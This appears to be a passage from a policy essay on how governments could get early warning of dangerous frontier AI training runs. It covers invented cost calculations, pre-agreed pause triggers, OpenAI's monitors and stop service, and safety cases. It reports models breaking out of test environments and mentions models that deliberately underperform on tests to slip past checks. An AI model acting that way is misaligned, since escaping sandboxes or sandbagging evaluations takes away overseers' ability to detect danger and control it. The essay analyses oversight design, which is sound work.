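The risk to secrecy depends on what form the information takes as well as when it is shared. A government could keep a checkpoint score, which is a single number, in a locked file. The checkpoint itself is a copy of a model worth stealing. So is a finished model, which is why the June order promises developers protection against hackers, insiders and disclosure. If officials run their tests on the developer's machines, the weights never leave the company, but the developer can see the questions, so classified tests can't easily be run that way. Keeping both the questions and the weights secret requires a secure site that both sides trust, and building one takes longer than testing a single model.

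Notice of a planned run discloses fewer secrets than testing a model during training or before release, but it also reveals the least about danger. It is the only one of the three that can improve the other two, because officials who know the date of a checkpoint or release can have tests, staff and secure computers ready.

### What each source might be worth: an illustrative calculation

A numerical example can show how the trade-off between earlier, vaguer evidence and later, clearer evidence works. All the inputs here are invented, so the results are only illustrative.

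Suppose that one planned run in ten would produce a dangerous model, so the probability p is 0.1. A dangerous model that nobody stops does harm L of 100. Officials can take a precaution, such as a delay with much tighter security, that costs c of 5 and prevents the harm completely if it comes in time. Officials with a test take the precaution only when it raises an alarm. Then, averaged over many runs,

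**expected loss = c × P(alarm) + L × (missed cases + caught cases acted on too late),**

where each quantity in the brackets is a share of all runs.

With no information before release, officials do nothing and lose an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 per run. With notice alone, they know that a run is coming but not whether it is dangerous. They can prevent all the harm by taking the precaution every time, at a loss of 5 per run.

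Suppose a mid-run signal detects 70 percent of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 20 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 produce dangerous models and 900 produce harmless ones. The signal gives 70 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so officials take the precaution 250 times, for a loss of 1,250. The 30 dangerous models it misses do harm of 3,000, which brings the total loss to 4,250, or 4.25 per run. On the same assumptions, a test of the finished model that detects 95 percent of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless ones would reduce the total to 1,200, or 1.20 per run.

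| Information | Precautions per 1,000 runs | Dangerous models missed | Loss per run if every alarm is in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before release | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Notice, with the precaution every time | 1,000 | 0 | 5 |
| Mid-run signal | 250 | 30 | 4.25 |
| Finished-model test | 140 | 5 | 1.2 |

The last column assumes that officials always act in time. Suppose that they do so for only a share t of the correct alarms. If d is the share of dangerous models detected and f the share of harmless ones that raise a false alarm, the loss is

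**c × [p × d + (1 − p) × f] + p × L × (1 − d × t).**

For the mid-run signal this comes to 11.25 − 7t, which is below 5, the cost of taking the precaution every time, only if t is above about 89 percent. At 80 percent, relying on the signal costs 5.65 per run, so officials would do better to take the precaution every time.

The loss for the finished-model test is 10.7 − 9.5t, where t is the share of its alarms that come in time. The test does worse than a mid-run signal that is always in time if t is below about 68 percent, and also worse than the blanket precaution if t is below 60 percent.

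Whether a government could reach those percentages depends mainly on whether the harm can happen before release. If the harm would come from customers' use, an alarm is in time as long as it comes before release, and the 30-day period might be enough. If thieves, insiders or the model itself could do harm as soon as capable weights exist, many of the test's alarms come too late however quickly officials work. With these inputs, the finished-model test does worse than an always-timely mid-run signal once about a third of dangerous models cause harm before officials can respond to the test.

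If testers miss the deadline and the developer releases the model anyway, officials have no information, and the loss is 10 instead of 1.2. When this happens in 20 percent of reviews, the average loss rises to about 3. At 35 percent, again about a third, the test is no better than the mid-run signal. An extension that lets the testers finish is worth giving if the loss from the delay is less than 8.8, the difference between 10 and 1.2. The loss from the precaution itself is only 5.

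### What changes the ranking

The next table varies p and L, keeps c at 5, and assumes that every alarm comes in time. Only the ratio of L to c affects the ranking, so halving the cost of the precaution has the same effect on it as doubling the harm.

| p | L | No information | Notice, precaution every time | Mid-run signal | Finished-model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 2 | 5 | 1.65 | 0.44 |
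| 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 4.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 5 | 10.75 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 31.25 | 5.7 |

When dangerous models are rare or the harm is modest, a blanket precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. Officials then need a way to tell dangerous runs from harmless ones, and even a crude mid-run signal can be useful. In the first row, the finished-model test needs only 36 percent of its alarms to come in time to beat the mid-run signal.

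When danger is common or the harm is very large, missed cases matter most. Taking the precaution on every run then does better than acting on the mid-run signal, even with perfect timing, once p exceeds about 12 percent with L at 100, or once L exceeds 125 with p at 0.1. Acting on the finished-model test remains better than the blanket precaution until p reaches 50 percent in the first case or L reaches 860 in the second. In the last row, where the harm is 200 times the cost of the precaution, the best policy is to take the precaution on every run, and officials need only notice of the run to do that.

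That result depends on a precaution that always works and costs the same small amount each time. Better security for the weights of every large run might come close. Delaying every frontier model by months would cost far more than 5 and would give companies a strong reason to split up their runs or train abroad. In the original example, if the precaution cost 15, taking it every time would be worse than doing nothing.

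The mid-run figures are probably optimistic. Nobody has tracked dangerous skills through a frontier run, so the 70 percent detection rate is a guess. If the signal detected fewer than about 62 percent of dangerous models and still gave false alarms for 20 percent of harmless ones, it would do worse than the blanket precaution even if officials always acted in time.

### Using more than one source

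Governments can combine notice of a planned run, a mid-run signal and a test of the finished model. Suppose officials always act in time on a mid-run alarm, and test the finished version of every model that raised none. If only half of the final test's alarms come in time, the same numbers give an average loss of about 3.1 per run for the mid-run signal and the final test together, compared with 4.25 for the mid-run signal alone and 5.95 for the final test alone.

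Combining the mid-run signal with the final test beats using either alone when between about 11 and 92 percent of the final test's alarms come in time to act on. Below that range, the final test adds precautions that come too late to help. Above it, the final test works well enough alone that the mid-run signal mostly adds false alarms. The calculation assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. A skill that appears in the last days of training fits this assumption, because the first test would miss it but the second would not. A model that deliberately underperforms on tests might deceive both, in which case the second test would add less than the calculation suggests.

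Notice of a planned run can help even if officials never take a blanket precaution, because it can allow staff and tests to be ready. If that raised the share of final-test alarms that come in time from 60 to 80 percent, the loss would fall from 5 to 3.1 per run.

Notice could also help officials decide which runs deserve a precaution. Suppose the details in a notice, such as biological data or a very large compute budget, divided the runs into two equal groups, with an 18 percent chance of danger in one and 2 percent in the other, so that the average was still 10 percent. Officials who took the precaution only in the first group would lose 3.5 per run, less than they would lose using the mid-run signal at its best. GPT-5 is a reason to doubt that compute alone would sort runs this well. Data sources and the developer's own forecast might do better, if the developer reports them honestly.

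## Could responses agreed in advance make a short warning enough?

The invented government needs 38 days to respond because it starts work only when a report arrives. Officials could do much of that work before the run begins. If they agree with the developer on which test result matters and what will happen in response, they only have to confirm the result during the run.

Two leading companies proposed versions of this on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes a series of capability thresholds, each of which developers could pass only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026),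 one of them would make it possible to block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass set limits without matching progress on safeguards.

### What has to be settled beforehand

A pre-agreed trigger needs an indicator (what testers measure), a threshold (the value that prompts action), a verifier who confirms the result, a default action that follows unless somebody intervenes, and a person or body that may lift that action. The default action saves the most time because training stops while officials argue, when it would normally continue.

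OpenAI already applies a rule like this to misbehaviour inside its own systems. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors watch its more capable models during reinforcement learning and during tests that involve tools. If a monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

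| Part | OpenAI's alert rule | OpenAI's November proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Suspicious behaviour that monitors flag | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| Threshold | Likely breach of a critical security boundary | Several levels, with no values yet |
| Verifier | OpenAI's own teams | Left open |
| Default action | Pause after 30 minutes | No progress past the threshold without sufficient safeguards |
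| Who may lift it | OpenAI | Left open |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average training loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" it has. OpenAI wants the safeguards test for the first threshold to focus on monitorability (how well people can tell what a model is doing) because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

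### A trigger in a 100-day run

Suppose a company gives notice of a 100-day training run and agrees the following terms with the government before the run starts. All the values are invented.

| Part | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of the steps in a simulated network attack that a copy of the checkpoint completes, after brief training to follow instructions |
| Threshold | 60 percent of the steps |
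| Verifier | Approved evaluators who already work inside the company and repeat the test themselves |
| Default action | The company saves a checkpoint and stops the run within a day of confirmation |
| Who may lift it | The government's testing centre; the pause lapses after 30 days unless the centre renews it |

The company tests a checkpoint every ten days and, as in the earlier example, needs ten more days for the results. The day 40 checkpoint completes 45 percent of the steps and the day 50 checkpoint completes 63 percent. The second result arrives on day 60. The evaluators confirm it by day 63, and the run stops on day 64. Without the agreement, the government would need its usual 38 days, and its order would take effect on day 98.

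The company can also use later checkpoints. Only 14 days now pass between saving a checkpoint and stopping the run, instead of 48, so a checkpoint from as late as day 85, rather than day 51, could still lead to a stop before the end. Later checkpoints are closer to the finished model, so their scores are easier to interpret. The company can also set the threshold closer to the dangerous level, because the model trains less before the run stops. If a checkpoint is saved on day 50, the computation used to train the model grows by 28 percent by a stop on day 64, but would almost double by a stop on day 98.

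Officials can then use the pause to do the analysis they skipped. If the analysis takes two weeks, as it did when the Commerce Department and Anthropic examined Fable 5 in June, it ends on day 78. If the centre is satisfied, the run resumes and finishes on day 114.

Officials who agree on the terms in advance still have to decide what 60 percent means, and they have to do so before anyone has seen the model. They have more time, especially if they receive notice months ahead, but less evidence. Confirmation in three days also requires evaluators on site and tests that are ready.

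### A fixed wait instead of a measurement

Another of Amodei's principles needs no indicator and would stop a company from using a powerful new model to help build its successor until 60 to 90 days after training. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) quotes him comparing it to a reactor's "control rod". Sixty days would be long enough if testers took ten days to report on the finished model and the government then took its usual 38 days to respond.

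Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days. The worked example took the same time to get from checkpoint to stop, so the wait would leave no margin even with a pre-agreed response. The wait also covers only one use of the model. It doesn't prevent theft of the weights, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account that quotes the essay, notes that Anthropic exempts safety work.

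### How quickly a company can stop

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a frontier developer can interrupt its work at short notice. It halted or delayed work several times in three months, after models broke out of test environments and after it found that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
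| After the Hugging Face attack in July | Use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Until it had checked each job |
| August | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Until it had moved each job to a safer environment |
| August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
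| September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |

The 28 August date comes from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the length of the September pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

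Astra is the closest case to a capability trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity and applied the stricter rules without waiting for proof. On 18 August many Astra jobs were still paused.

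OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a model's output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that must authorise each research job's requests for model output. When a monitor or a person orders a stop, the service refuses further requests, and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request. This should work well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates text as it trains. Pretraining doesn't depend on such requests, so OpenAI would have to stop a pretraining run another way.

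In all of these cases, the company stopped its own work for reasons it accepted. They show that a stop is technically easy and that a company can survive one, but not that a company would stop as quickly over an outsider's finding that it disputed.

### Safety cases between stages

On 28 September OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, like those that nuclear operators submit. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that aviation uses them too, and think they could support companies' own rules and government regulation.

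According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that used a model as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to customers. According to OpenAI's policy statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company had already added a compulsory alignment test for Astra before wider internal use.

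A safety case requires the developer to show that continuing is safe. It would save a government little time if officials began reading it only when a model crossed the threshold, so they would do better to require it in advance. In the worked example, if the company had filed its case before day 30 and officials had approved it for scores up to 75 percent, the 63 percent result would not have stopped the run.

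*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context". It is unclear how much such an argument can prove about a training run, which changes the system while the argument is supposed to hold. OpenAI treats rigorous safety cases as a distant goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. For now, its own employees approve its safety cases.

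### Promises that companies can revise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a trigger of its own, a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections.

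In November Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is insufficient. The company chose to wait even though, nine months earlier, it had given up its promise to do so. That speaks well of its judgement in this case, but a government can't plan its response around a company's future judgement and needs a commitment that holds when stopping is expensive.

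Only a law could provide that, and President Trump opposes one. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September that he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but he can veto their bills. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in areas such as AI safety, puts the new majorities at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

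80,000 Hours expects that only another shock on the scale of the Hugging Face attack would produce such a majority, and wants people to draft good laws before it comes. This applies the same idea to legislation. Congress would still need some time to pass a bill, but it wouldn't have to write one during the crisis.

### Redirecting the work instead of stopping it

The most developed conditional plan comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). It responds to a letter, signed in July by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, that asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP thinks "pace" is too vague and proposes an if-then rule. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and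 staff to other work, either making existing AI more widely useful or making further automation safer.

This could make agreement easier. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect nobody to cross the thresholds, so they lose little by accepting them. People who disagree with them are protected if the doubters turn out to be wrong. IFP also says that paced research could still be much faster than today's.

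IFP doesn't propose values for the thresholds. It asks how much time policymakers would have to make decisions if progress stayed exponential. In the most worrying scenario it considers, jumps as large as the one with Claude Mythos could come every week or even every day. At that pace, the 14 days in the worked example would be too long, and only an automatic rule inside the company, like OpenAI's 30-minute one, could be fast enough.

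### If the indicator misses the danger

A trigger works only if the number that sets it off tracks the danger. Perplexity is a weak candidate on its own. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Largely because of such gains, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks despite using less training compute.

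OpenAI's answer is to combine perplexity with other evaluations. It also helps to set the threshold well below the dangerous level and to score the steps of an attack separately. Another option is to monitor what models do. The monitor that caught the September incident looked for forbidden behaviour, so it didn't have to estimate the model's general ability.

These replies are good enough for gradual skills and careless models. None is convincing for a skill that appears between two tests without early signs, or for a model that deliberately underperforms. A biological weapons skill may also leave nothing for a behaviour monitor to detect until somebody uses the model to build a weapon.

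### Training around the threshold

A company facing an automatic halt has a strong reason to keep its score below the threshold. It could skip a test, prompt the model badly, or stop the run at 59 percent and finish the work in a later run that the agreement doesn't cover.

Careful drafting deals with most of this. The verifier should choose the tasks and draw out the model's abilities itself. The agreement should cover every model built from the same checkpoint, including those used only by staff. A missing result should count as crossing the line, just as a failure of Control Room blocks all requests. Some ways of staying below the line are welcome. If a company removes hacking material from the training data and the model really is worse at hacking, the agreement has worked, although testers would need to check that brief further training doesn't restore the skill.

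A perplexity threshold would be easier to get around. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking can improve a model about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A company could then stop pretraining before reaching the threshold and get much of the missing ability afterwards. InfoCom also says that OpenAI's published perplexity values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. No response works against a company that hides a run altogether unless the government can inspect data centres, and the checks Belfield proposes would take years to build.

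### The cost of false alarms

Repeated testing produces many false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly puts 5 percent of harmless checkpoints over the threshold, and the company tests nine times in a 100-day run. If the errors are independent, 37 percent of harmless runs will set off at least one alarm. Confirming each alarm with a second test that has different tasks and the same error rate would cut this to about 2 percent. But the second test corrects only for chance errors, so it won't help if the threshold itself is in the wrong place.

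OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that its August security work delayed frontier research. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference that OpenAI monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) compares this to giving up a fifth of an advanced cluster, but that overstates the burden because the 20 percent applies only to the monitored work.

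A company can limit the loss from a pause by resuming from the saved checkpoint and by giving idle chips other work, as IFP suggests. That work should not include experiments for the next model, because the pause would then speed up that model while delaying the current one.

The trust lost through false alarms is harder to restore than the time. After two or three, engineers and officials will be tempted to raise the threshold or confirm results less carefully. Graded responses would help. For example, a score of 50 percent might lead only to tighter security and a warning to defenders, and 60 percent to a halt. If halts had a time limit and the reasons for any extension were published, I think this approach would be convincing for pauses of two or three weeks. It is much less convincing for a pause of several months, which a company might not be able to afford even once.

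A trigger for a pause also gives power to whoever can lift the pause. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued, in a reaction that Freedom Bunker quotes, that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator nobody checks and that large companies would end up writing its rules. Fixed terms partly answer this, because officials who have to act on a published threshold have less room to punish a company they dislike than they had in June, when the Commerce Department gave almost no explanation. They could still refuse to lift a pause, so the time limit matters as much as the threshold.

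### Rivals who keep going

Trump has used the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom. Amodei also takes the risk seriously. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that lead over China. A two-week pause is 4 to 8 percent, which a country could accept once or twice, but not after every run.

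Domestic rivals are an easier problem than foreign ones, because a law that applied the same trigger to every American developer would remove the disadvantage that OpenAI complains of. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki asked developers on 22 November to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold. A voluntary agreement would be weaker than a law, since any company could leave it when a competitor pulled ahead.

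Amodei proposes protecting the American lead over China by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and guarding model weights. With a longer lead, American companies could pause more often. IFP would add talks with Beijing on joint guidelines and ways to verify them.

The reply is convincing when the trigger concerns security. If a company pauses because thieves could steal its weights, the pause protects its lead, since theft could immediately give that lead to a rival. 80,000 Hours thinks legislation requiring companies to protect their weights from theft before training more powerful models could win support from both parties.

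It isn't convincing when the trigger concerns a model's abilities. Export controls can slow a rival but can't make it stop at the same threshold, and neither government can yet confirm that the other's developers have stopped. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders draw the opposite conclusion from Trump's. They have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. A pause after a crossed threshold would have the same problem as a ban, but it would give a rival weeks instead of years.
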